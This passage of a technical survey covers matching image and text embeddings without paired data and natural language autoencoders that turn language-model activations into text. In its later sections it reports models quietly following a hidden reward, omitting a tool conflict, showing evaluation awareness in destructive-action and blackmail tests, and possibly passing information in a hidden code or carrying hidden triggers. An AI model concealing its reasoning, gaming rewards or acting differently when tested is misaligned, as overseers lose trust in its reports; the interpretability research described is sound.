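| Dog and plane | 0.8 | 0.85 |

There are six ways to assign the three names to the three groups. We measure the error of each by comparing every distance between two groups with the distance between their assigned names, then adding up the squared differences. The correct matching has an error of 0.1² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.015. Swapping "cat" and "dog" gives 0.1² + 0.05² + 0.15² = 0.035. Swapping "cat" and "plane" gives 0.675, mainly because we then compare the short distance between cats and dogs with the long one between planes and dogs. All four matchings that misname the planes have an error of at least 0.675.

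The correct matching beats the cat–dog swap by only 0.02, which equals 2 × (0.9 − 0.8) × (0.95 − 0.85). The program can tell which group is the cats only because both models place cats slightly farther from planes than they place dogs. If the language model's distance between cat and plane had been 0.80, the swap would have had the lower cost, 0.0125 against 0.0225. An error of that size would have been far too small to make the program confuse cats with planes.

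More categories add more evidence. In general, swapping the names of groups a and b raises the cost by

2 Σ (X_ak − X_bk) · (Y_ak − Y_bk)

where X holds the image model's distances, Y holds the language model's, and k runs over all the other categories. A kennel, for example, should be closer to dogs than to cats in both models. But two similar categories are at similar distances from almost everything else, so most terms are tiny, and small disagreements between the models can make the sum negative. Fine distinctions therefore fail first. If every term is zero, the two names are interchangeable, which is ambiguity by symmetry again.

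Finding the cheapest matching is a *quadratic assignment problem*. We look for the matching π that minimises

Σ ( X_ij − Y_π(i)π(j) )²

The problem is "quadratic" because each term depends on two choices. We can't score the guess that one group is the cats without also guessing which group is the dogs. When Luo and colleagues matched ancient words with their relatives, each possible match could be scored on its own, and standard methods can solve such problems for thousands of words. No known method solves every large quadratic problem in a reasonable time, and N categories have N! possible matchings.

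The *Gromov–Wasserstein distance* comes from a more general version of the problem, in which a group can divide its weight among several names. If T_ij is the weight that group i gives to name j, we minimise

Σ ( X_ik − Y_jl )² · T_ij · T_kl

This version also works when the two sides have different numbers of items, as collections of photographs and captions usually do.

### Naming ten categories

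Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried this with more than 30 image models and 27 language models. For each category in a labelled photograph collection, they averaged the embeddings of its photographs and, separately, the embeddings of short texts that named it. A program then received only the distances between the image averages and the distances between the text averages. With ten categories, it could try all 3.6 million matchings and so was guaranteed to find the one that made the two sets of distances agree best.

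Most combinations of models named more categories correctly than the 10% expected from guessing. The best image model was DINOv2, which learned from pictures without labels or captions, so text can't have taught it where to place the categories. On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, it named 80% of the categories correctly with one language model and 100% with another. It also reached 100% on CINIC-10, which has the same ten categories in sharper pictures.

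The program was not given the names of the groups, but people had already grouped the photographs. To remove this help, Schnaus and colleagues had a clustering program sort the CIFAR-10 photographs into ten groups, matched the centres of the groups with the ten names, and gave each photograph the name of its group. With the best pair of models, 51.1% of photographs received the right name, compared with 37.3% with a different language model. This classifier used no labelled pictures, but it was given the number of categories and their names.

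A nearly optimal matching can still be a poor translation. In one ten-category test, where lower scores are better, random matchings averaged 1.81 and the best possible matching scored 0.32. A standard approximate method reached 0.55 but named only 38% of categories correctly, while two programs that always found the best matching named all of them correctly. In the three-category example, swapping cat and dog scores almost as well as the correct answer but gets two of the three names wrong. Approximate methods often stop at a *local optimum*, a matching that no small change improves, and a local optimum may be nearly worthless for this task.

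The search slows down as the number of categories grows, and Schnaus and colleagues could prove that they had found the best-fitting matching only for up to 40 categories. Larger sets also contain categories that are more alike, so the best-fitting matching is less likely to be correct. To find larger problems that would work, the researchers used the correct matching to select categories whose distances agreed well in both models. Many of these sets, mostly with fewer than 40 categories, produced accurate matches. Such sets therefore exist, but someone with an unknown code would have no way to select them without already knowing the correct matching.

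On the 100 categories of a related collection, accuracy fell faster for DINOv2 than for CLIP, which was trained on captioned images. DINOv2 may represent broad categories much as language models do, but finer ones differently. Schnaus and colleagues also note that some concepts, such as "freedom of speech", have no obvious visual counterpart.

### From categories to individual photographs

The follow-up paper *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) uses no labels or lists of categories. Its method, GeoWarP, takes a set of image embeddings and a separate set of caption embeddings, and searches for a rotation that aligns one set with the other. It finds its first rotation much as mini-vec2vec does, by repeatedly matching clusters between the two sets. With 30 clusters in each set, the matching is a quadratic assignment problem small enough to solve well.

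GeoWarP then refines the rotation over 100 rounds. In each round, it draws 10,000 images and 10,000 captions at random, rotates the images, pairs each with a different caption to maximize total similarity, and refits the rotation. This procedure, known as *Wasserstein Procrustes*, fails if it starts from random guesses about which items match, so the quality of the cluster matching matters most. In a test with two text models, replacing mini-vec2vec's search program with a better one reduced the error from 0.070 to 0.000 before any refinement.

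That error is the share of wrong answers that rank above the right one. For a photograph, we sort all the captions by their closeness to the translated image and find what share of the wrong ones come before its own. A perfect translator scores 0, and guessing scores 0.5.

The researchers tested 21 combinations of seven image models and three language models. They took images from one half of the MSCOCO training photographs and captions from the other half, so no photograph's own caption was included. GeoWarP usually found the right region of the caption space but rarely the right caption. Its average error was 0.154, compared with 0.223 for mini-vec2vec, while vec2vec was mostly close to chance. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, had an error of 0.0006. In the test set of 40,504 photographs, GeoWarP ranked about 6,200 wrong captions ahead of the right one on average,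 and CLIP ranked about 24.

Schnaus and colleagues translated captions into image embeddings and passed the embeddings to an image generator that had never processed any text. The resulting pictures usually showed the right kind of object and scene but often lacked the details. To score the pictures, they had one program write questions about each caption and another answer those questions from the picture.

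| How captions reached the image generator | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary translation | 27% |
| GeoWarP, no pairs | 55% |
| GeoWarP, 100 pairs | 62% |
| Different generator, trained on tens of millions of pairs | 82% |

The language model in this test had MSCOCO captions in its training data. With a model that did not, the score without pairs fell to 42%. So the method doesn't depend on that overlap, although the overlap may have helped.

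The images and captions also came from the same collection of photographs, which made them easier to match. When the captions came from a different collection, the average error rose from 0.154 to 0.236, mostly because of one of the three language models. This was still a small domain gap, because both collections describe everyday scenes.

Outside photographs and captions, results varied much more. The researchers tested 14 pairs of data types, including galaxy images with spectra and two kinds of measurement on the same cells, and six stayed close to chance. Those six included brain recordings paired with words, and tissue slides paired with scans of the same patients. Success depended strongly on *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares the similarities between items in one model with those between the same items in the other. A score of 1 means the patterns are the same, and none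 of the six failures scored above 0.25. But calculating CKA requires matched items, so someone with an unknown code can't use it to decide whether to trust a translation. Schnaus and colleagues acknowledge that they have no reliable substitute.

Matching can swap even coarse categories. In one experiment on four laboratory cell lines, a typical run of GeoWarP separated the lines correctly but swapped two of them when matching. Someone without the correct answers would have seen four neat clusters in each dataset and had no reason to suspect an error.

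### Pooling several models

Researchers can usually run several image models on the same pictures, and *From Pairwise to Collective* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses this to make the image and text clouds more alike before aligning them. When seven image models process the same photograph, we know that the seven embeddings belong together, and the same is true when three language models process one caption. These pairs lie within a modality, so we can't use them to tell which caption belongs to which photograph.

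The method builds an image pool by joining all the image models' embeddings of each photograph into one long vector and compressing it to 768 numbers. It builds a text pool from captions in the same way, then runs GeoWarP once to connect the two pools. Finally, it fits a rotation between each model and its own pool, which is easy because those pairs are known. Translation from an image model to a language model goes through the image pool and then the text pool.

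The errors and failed runs in the table cover the same 21 combinations of models, with five runs each. A run counts as failed if its error is above 0.05. The last column covers only 12 of the combinations and shows how often the program found a correct caption for a photograph among the 5,000 captions of 1,000 photographs in another collection, Flickr30k.

| Method | Average error | Failed runs | Correct caption ranked first |
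|---|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 0.478 | 105 of 105 | 0.1% |
| mini-vec2vec | 0.230 | 102 of 105 | 1.1% |
| GeoWarP | 0.146 | 68 of 105 | 6.2% |
| Pooled models | 0.010 | 0 of 105 | 22.0% |
| Rotation fitted to 41,391 true pairs | 0.004 | 0 of 105 | 36.0% |

Pooling removed most of the error, probably because the peculiarities of individual models partly cancel out. The two pools had a CKA of 0.73, while separate pairs of models scored between 0.48 and 0.68. Image-caption pairs could still add some accuracy, but even a rotation fitted to more than 41,000 of them (last row) ranked the correct caption first for only 36% of photographs. Much of the remaining difference between image models and language models would therefore persist even with a better rotation.

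Yin and colleagues also examined why GeoWarP failed on single pairs of models. In 44 of 48 milder failures, the pooled translation scored better than GeoWarP's own on the quantity that GeoWarP is designed to maximise, so the search had missed a better answer. But in 15 of the 17 worst failures, the wrong translation had the higher score, so searching longer would not have helped.

Pooling could not solve the second problem for X-rays and other medical scans paired with their captions, or for molecules paired with descriptions. A rotation fitted to true pairs gave errors of 0.15 for the scans and 0.056 for the molecules, so a useful translation existed in both cases. Without pairs, the pooled method gave errors of 0.51 and 0.52, and these useless translations scored better on the method's own measure than the ones fitted to true pairs. The evidence pointed clearly to the wrong dictionary,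 as in the warehouse example where the people's crate held only 30% red objects.

The collection of models also provides a partial check on a translation without an answer key. Yin and colleagues measured how well a translation's matches agreed with those from other pairs of models, excluding any pair that shared a model with it. Across 161 translations, 124 of which had failed, a successful translation had higher agreement than a failed one in 97% of comparisons, against 87% for GeoWarP's own score. This check could help recognise which run worked, a problem vec2vec left open. But the level of agreement that indicates success varies with the data. A cut-off chosen on MSCOCO rejected 13 of 20 good translations on another set of photographs. If all the models led to the same wrong swap, their agreement would make the error look more convincing.

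When both sides were text, pooling came much closer to the accuracy of a rotation fitted to true pairs. Between English and Chinese transcripts of TED talks, the method ranked the right sentence first 89.5% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the rotation.

### Do image and language models converge?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis gives a reason to expect such methods to improve. In the original version by Huh and colleagues, models should become more alike as they grow, even if some learn from text and others from images or sound. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real objects. On this view, pictures and sentences are both shadows of the same world, and a sufficiently capable model recovers that world.

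Their main evidence was a measure called *mutual nearest neighbours*. For a given item in a collection of captioned images, the image model lists the ten most similar images and the language model lists the ten most similar captions. The score is the share of items that appear on both lists. On 1,024 images from Wikipedia, stronger language models had higher scores when compared with image models.

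Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that this test was too easy. In a collection of 1,024 items, a photograph of a car may have only a few other vehicles near it, and both models list those because the collection has nothing closer. With millions of items, both models can find good matches that are different items. The image model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model can find a caption about the same make of car.

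For one pair of image and text models, the overlap between lists of ten dropped from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million. The lists went from sharing between one and two items on average to usually sharing none. The lower score is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million for the larger collection. Two models of the same modality kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections, so having more candidates doesn't fully explain the drop. The score for images and text also stayed stable when the lists grew with the collection, so that each always covered the nearest 1%.

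So the two modalities share broad neighbourhoods but not close ones. This explains why measures that are all supposed to capture "alignment" can give such different impressions:

| Measure | What it mostly reflects | Images compared with text |
|---|---|---|
| Ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 | Broad neighbourhoods | 0.135 |
| Ten nearest neighbours among 15 million | Very fine distinctions | 0.008 |
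| CKA | The few largest contrasts in the data | 83–92% of the score for two image models |
| Rank correlation of all distances | The whole arrangement, large and small | 51–58% of the score for two image models |

The last two rows come from a test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, for which a language model wrote long captions. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three largest contrasts in each model, the rank correlation between images and text was 0.75. Adding the finer structure reduced it to 0.55. Because CKA gives most weight to the largest contrasts, it can be high even when the detail doesn't match. GeoWarP starts from broad clusters, which may also be why CKA predicts its success so well.

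A short caption such as "A bus in a street" can't identify the most similar photograph of a bus. Koepke and colleagues tested captions of up to 500 words, and agreement improved, but the gains stopped at around 100 to 250 words. The fine structure within a category was very similar across language models, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, so it is not noise. The remaining disagreement between images and words looks more like feature mismatch, where both codes contain detail but arrange it by different properties, such as a car's pose in one and its make in the other.

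In the paper, the rank correlation between images and text within single ImageNet categories reached 77–85% of the level for two image models. For the centres of the categories, the correlation was 0.79, about 84% of the lowest score for two image models. By this measure, images and long captions agreed about as well on fine detail as on coarse structure, relative to the agreement between two image models. The evidence that *nearest neighbours* differ is strong, but these figures do not support the claim that everything within a category differs.

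Huh and colleagues had already accepted that agreement would have a limit if pictures and text contain different information. The dispute is partly about how much that limit matters, which for a translator depends on the task. The coarse agreement that both sides accept can be enough to tell buses from giraffes, but not to find one photograph among millions.

### Do stronger language models still align better?

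The second part of the dispute is whether language models align more closely with image models as they do better on tests of reasoning and general knowledge. The models Huh tested suggested that they do. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original Wikipedia images and found that this alignment had levelled off in the newest ones.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, questioned the use of Wikipedia captions, which are short and often describe little of what the picture shows. They compared 21 language models on several collections, again using ten neighbours among 1,024 items. The correlation between a language model's score on a general-knowledge test and its alignment with an image model was 0.46 for Wikipedia and 0.66 for DOCCI, a collection with detailed human-written descriptions. After another model summarised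 the DOCCI descriptions to a tenth of their length, the correlation was still 0.59, so clean and relevant captions seem to matter more than long ones. Scores on a mathematics test did not correlate significantly with alignment, which makes sense if the shared structure concerns knowledge of the visible world.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A correlation across old and new models can be strong even if the newest ones have levelled off, and Herbst and colleagues did not test whether the newest models follow the earlier trend. Herbst and colleagues also worked only at the coarse scale, where Koepke and colleagues agree that a trend exists. On a million Wikipedia items, the trend almost disappeared for lists of ten and returned for lists that covered 1% of the collection. The best-supported conclusion is that stronger language models organise broad visual categories more like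 image models do, at least when the captions are informative. Neither study provides evidence that fine structure is converging.

Herbst and colleagues also report scores for comparison. On MSCOCO and DOCCI, separately trained image and language models scored just above 0.3, while two models of the same modality scored about 0.5. The separately trained models scored higher than CLIP's image and text halves, although CLIP is far better at finding the right caption. CLIP's training puts each photograph near its own caption, but doesn't require the photograph's neighbours to match the caption's. The neighbour score therefore measures how similarly two models arrange items, and can be a poor guide to how well a translator between them would work.

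### Which pictures match best

Alignment also varies widely between images, which average scores don't show. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) rotated the embeddings of four image models into a common space and measured how far the models' embeddings of each of the 1,024 Wikipedia images were from their average. For images that the four models embedded similarly, alignment with language models was up to twice as high as for images they embedded differently. Two of the four models were trained on captions, which may explain part of the effect, but it also appeared for the two that were not.

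In *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, Saha, He and Khosla (2026) found that agreement across a large group of image models was highest for clear, typical examples of a category and lowest for cluttered, ambiguous or unusual pictures. If the same holds for translation into words, a translator trained without paired examples should do best on an ordinary photograph of a dog, whose caption a person could easily have guessed. It would be least reliable on unusual pictures, where we would learn most from a description of what the model had represented.

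## Language-model activations: describing them in words and rebuilding them

The image methods looked up captions that people had already written. Nobody has written descriptions of a language model's activations, so a program has to compose them, and there is no correct version to compare them with. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead test whether a second program can rebuild an activation from its description alone. If it can, the description must carry much of the activation's information. They call the pair of programs a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA). An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then restores the input from that list, and an NLA does the same with English text in place of the numbers.

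### Two programs and one score

The language model under study is the *target model*, and its settings stay fixed. It reads a text, and the researchers record its activation h at one layer for one token (a word or word fragment). They scale every activation to length 1, so only its direction matters. An NLA then has two parts:

- The *verbaliser* is a copy of the target model. It receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description z of fewer than 500 tokens.
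- The *reconstructor* is a copy of the target's layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z and produces a vector R(z).

Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

The usual score is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), where h̄ is the average of all activations:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

A reconstructor that always outputs the average activation scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If always outputting the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA reduces it to 0.15, the FVE is 0.70.

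One training step works like this:

1. Draw a batch of activations from the target model.
2. Have the verbaliser write several descriptions of each.
3. Run the reconstructor on every description and measure the squared error.
4. Adjust the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a lower error earning a higher reward.
5. Adjust the reconstructor so that each description leads to a vector closer to the original activation.

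Suppose four descriptions of one activation lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The average is 0.3, so the fourth step makes descriptions like the first more likely and descriptions like the last less likely. This trains the verbaliser by comparing its own attempts, without using a correct description.

### How unpaired is the method?

The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In some early runs that started from plain copies of the target model, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added a KL penalty, based on the same divergence as belief matching, which lowers the reward as the verbaliser's word choices drift from those of its starting version. They also used a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and wrote a summary of what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one.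 The verbaliser learned to produce this summary from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. The warm start alone typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

Each activation is loosely paired with a summary because both come from the same text, much as an agent's message and a person's words could come from the same position on the road. But Claude wrote the summary without access to the activation, so it is a guess about the activation's content rather than a known translation. Both programs also start as copies of the target, which gives them most of its internal code. The reconstructor has a particular advantage because it copies the layers that turned the original text into h. Only the later training, on reconstruction, uses no pairs.

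In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) tested how much depends on Claude's guesses. They trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only the summaries. In one experiment, every summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Reconstruction training removed this sentence within 100 of 780 steps. A sentence that never changes takes up space and gives the reconstructor no information.

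In another experiment, Claude was told to make every statement in the summaries false. The table gives the FVE and the share of claims that a judge model found true of the text.

| Summaries | FVE after warm start | FVE after full training | True claims after warm start | True claims after full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

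The NLA that started from false summaries reconstructed activations almost as well as the other one, even though nearly everything it wrote was wrong. This is possible if the false statements vary consistently with the text. If a verbaliser always wrote "Portuguese" about Latin American subjects, the reconstructor could learn to reverse the substitution. Claude also tended to quote the last word of the snippet correctly even when told to say nothing true, and that word matters a great deal for reconstruction. When Zhang and Turner kept only the part of each summary that described the final token, the NLA still reached 0.67.

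Reconstruction training is good at removing uninformative text but does little to correct false text. Much of what is true in an NLA's descriptions probably comes from the summaries. The method therefore works without known translations of activations, but only if the model that writes the descriptions can already produce good guesses.

### Testing and rewriting the descriptions

For three Claude models, the FVE rose from its warm-start level to between 0.6 and 0.8. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran five tests whose answers were known from the text or the set-up. Performance improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations gave the right answer 83% of the time early in training and 86% at the end. A language model with access to the text would probably do well on all five tests, so they are useful for comparing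 NLAs but don't show that an NLA is needed.

An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 is also less impressive than it sounds. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. This result comes from a different model, but it suggests that a description could get much of its score by quoting the end of the text.

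The verbaliser and reconstructor might have learned a private code that carried information in punctuation or word order, where no reader would notice it. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. Translation would probably have destroyed a code hidden in the exact wording, but these changes reduced the FVE only slightly, and the reduction did not grow as training went on.

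Two other changes, shortening the description to two or three sentences and removing contradictions, did much more damage. Both take out information, so the researchers don't regard the damage as evidence of a hidden code. But at least one of any two contradictory claims is false, and the reconstructor still did worse when contradictions were removed. If a description gives 5, 6 and 10 apples in different places, the spread may help indicate that the number is small. The paraphrase tests can't rule out this kind of code, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the false claims too.

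### Changing a planned rhyme

An NLA can also write to the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally followed with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in this description. They ran the reconstructor on both versions, took the difference Δ between the two vectors, and added it to the original activation:

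h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the push. When α was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and the edit worked as intended about half the time, usually producing a rhyme with "mouse" or "house". Some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Using the difference between two reconstructions helps because errors common to both cancel out. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme.

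The experiment shows that the reconstructor's vectors have meaningful effects on the target model. It is weaker evidence that the verbaliser identified a plan correctly, because steering a model strongly towards "mouse" might make it mention a mouse even if it had planned nothing. Earlier work found such planning in another Claude model using different methods, which makes the verbaliser's interpretation more believable.

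A second edit avoids part of this problem because it doesn't name the outcome it caused. A user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and adding the resulting vector at one token produced more odd answers than adding a random vector did. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

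### Russian before vodka

The most convincing case, eventually supported by evidence from outside the model, involved early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The word "vodka" does not appear to have caused the switch, because the descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne". Across five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the eventual language well before the reply began and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

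The model seemed to treat the user as a native Russian speaker. This suggested that someone might have translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples. The descriptions had not mentioned faulty data, so a person still had to infer the problem. But it is hard to see what question would have led to the same idea, since nobody had a reason to ask about the user's native language.

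In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this account.

It is harder to check whether a model believes it is being tested, because nobody can observe such a belief directly. Anthropic reports that descriptions showed signs of *evaluation awareness* 16% of the time in a test of destructive actions while coding and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any one description referred to a test. Adding a vector associated with being tested raised the rate, and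 subtracting it lowered the rate. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it the same. The descriptions therefore respond to something connected with testing, but this may be the style of a benchmark rather than a belief. A realistic rewrite also removes that style, so a verbaliser that only recognised the style would show the same pattern. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only for comparison. In their blackmail test, the sampled descriptions indicated awareness less often than the model's own written reasoning did.

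### Right theme, wrong details

NLA descriptions often contain false claims about the text the target model was reading, which the researchers call *confabulation*. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the passage didn't mention. Zhang and Turner report that the Opus 4.6 NLA was accurate for 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about details.

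This pattern has at least two likely causes. The first is that the reward gives some credit for near misses, since naming the wrong king of the right dynasty still brings the reconstruction close to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that losing a true claim hurt reconstruction most, but that losing a false claim hurt more when it was related to the subject than when it was not. The second is the warm start on Claude's summaries, which are full of quotations and specific expectations. The verbaliser learned to write such details whether or not the activation supplied them. The translator of image-game messages added a colour to a bus for much the same reason.

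The paper's advice is to read for themes and give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, which were more often true. This should help with random errors but would not help with a mistake the verbaliser makes every time it processes a certain kind of activation.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, scored the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. One judge model received only the description and either answered questions about the text or picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates. Another judge model compared each claim in the description with the text.

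| Target model | Questions about the text | True continuation | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The last column counts any claim that the text doesn't support, whether or not the claim is false. Even so, the numbers are surprising beside those in the first two columns. A description can be very informative about a text and still make many claims that the text doesn't support. The descriptions also carry information beyond the general topic. Lek and colleagues asked questions such as who lent a book to whom, and compared the description of the right text with that of a near-identical text in which the roles were reversed. After a few hundred updates, the correct answer was typically about 3 to 11 times as likely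 with the right description as with the other, compared with 2 to 3 times after the warm start.

Findings differ on whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims in the Claude NLAs. Zhang and Turner saw true claims fall from 21% to 7.6%, and Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved on all three open models they trained. The difference may come from model size or how the judges counted. No one has found that better reconstruction, by itself, makes the claims more reliable.

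### What a good reconstruction leaves out

An FVE between 0.6 and 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. Variance doesn't measure importance, so some of what is missing may not matter, but the part of an activation that determines whether a model lies could be very small. If a feature accounts for 1% of the variance, mentioning it can raise the FVE by at most about 0.01, whereas describing the last few words accurately can raise it much more.

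Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, found that descriptions can leave out information the activation contains. He used a method very similar to NLAs, which he developed independently, training two modified copies of Qwen3-8B to turn a middle-layer activation into up to 128 tokens of text and back. He then gave the target model arithmetic problems such as "4 * 7 =" and examined the activation just before the answer. For problems with two-digit answers, the descriptions never gave the right number and contained its first digit only 52% of the time. A *linear probe*, which computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers using weights learned from labelled examples, identified the first digit every time.

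Probes also did better on six simple classification tasks, including these:

| Task | Linear probe | Judge reading the description |
|---|---|---|
| Sport or another subject | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Past tense or not | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Positive or negative review | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Identifying the language | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The last result is no better than guessing. Chalnev trained the system only on English text, so nothing in its training rewarded mentioning the language. Training on several languages raised the score to 78.5%. A probe needs labelled examples and can answer only one question, but it is the better tool for someone who already knows what to ask.

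Yet when Chalnev rebuilt an activation from its description and searched for the closest match among 1,000 activations, he found the original 95.7% of the time. He took this mainly as evidence that the cycle of describing and rebuilding worked, not that the descriptions were good. One description turned Alice giving apples to Bob into Sarah giving away marbles. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same distinction in its title, between identifying an activation and explaining it.

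Longer training can remove useful information from the descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 steps and tested them throughout. Every test score rose during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at indicating when a book was written and how the model had solved a mathematics problem. This is probably because space in the description is limited, and facts more useful for reconstruction replaced facts that would help an auditor.

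The squared error also has a blind spot of its own, which Lek and colleagues explain with a small example. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that says "east or west" rules out half the possibilities. For vectors of length 1, the expected error of a guess u is

E ‖H − u‖² = 2 − 2u · μ

where H is the unknown activation and μ is the average of the directions that remain possible. East and west average to zero, and so do all four directions, so the best achievable error is 2 with or without the description. The verbaliser earns nothing for this true and useful statement.

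Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor uses the description to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, the description "east or west" is enough to identify the answer as east, so it earns a reward. On three models, this method kept most of the gain in useful information, with less growth in unsupported claims and fewer badly written passages. It still doesn't reward truth directly, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may reward unsupported wording.

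Rewarding the NLA directly for truth also has a drawback. Bazzani and Mossing used a judge model to reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the NLA made fewer false claims, but mostly by becoming vaguer. Using the judge only for 50 extra steps at the end improved accuracy with little loss of detail. The judge can check only claims about the text, so claims about what the model was computing, which are the reason for having an NLA, remain unchecked.

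*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes changing the target model instead. The method trains the model together with simple linear readouts for chosen facts, so that those facts become easy to extract and check. Someone must choose the facts in advance, and the method can't help with a model that already exists. Other information may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention hidden triggers for bad behaviour, which a model may be unable to report even when other tools can detect them.

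### Training on questions with known answers

Researchers can avoid the round trip if they know something about an activation in advance. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a language model to answer questions about activations. The training conversations began with an instruction, for example to talk like a pirate. The researchers knew the instruction, so they could write questions about the assistant's manner and the correct answers. These are paired examples, as in translation, but the answers cover only what the researchers put into the conversation.

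*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extended this to about a million training examples. It added yes-or-no questions from existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive, and a task of predicting the words just before or after the activation. Any text can supply examples for the prediction task, because the text contains the answer. The trained *activation oracles* can accept questions that were not in their training data.

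Asking an oracle a question is convenient, but the question partly gives away the answer. An oracle asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" can guess from the question alone, whereas an NLA has no such cue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10%. When they asked one oracle why the assistant had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, the oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

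*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles for Qwen3 models often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and made things up when pressed for specifics. It attributes many of their apparent successes to *text inversion*, in which the oracle has learned to recover the words near an activation and can answer by paraphrasing them and drawing its own conclusions. Chalnev raises the same problem for round-trip methods. If a description of an activation from the middle of a calculation contains the solution, the verbaliser may have reconstructed the question and solved it itself. *Building Better Activation Oracles* tries to prevent text inversion by choosing training questions that can't be answered from nearby text, and reports modest improvements.

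### Secrets that are not in the transcript

The best test for text inversion uses information that isn't in the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* points out that only this kind of information can give a reader of activations an advantage over a reader of the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever using it. The oracle had trained only on activations from the original model, so it could not have learned the secret words in training. It named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The success rate is low, but the correct answers are good evidence that the oracle got some information from the activations.

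*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses NLAs to compare similar models. The method subtracts the original model's activation from the altered model's, which removes much of what both models represent about the text, and then describes the difference. These descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models. The method was less successful at detecting the effects of training on harmful advice, where it did better than a method with no access to activations but worse than the best existing tools.

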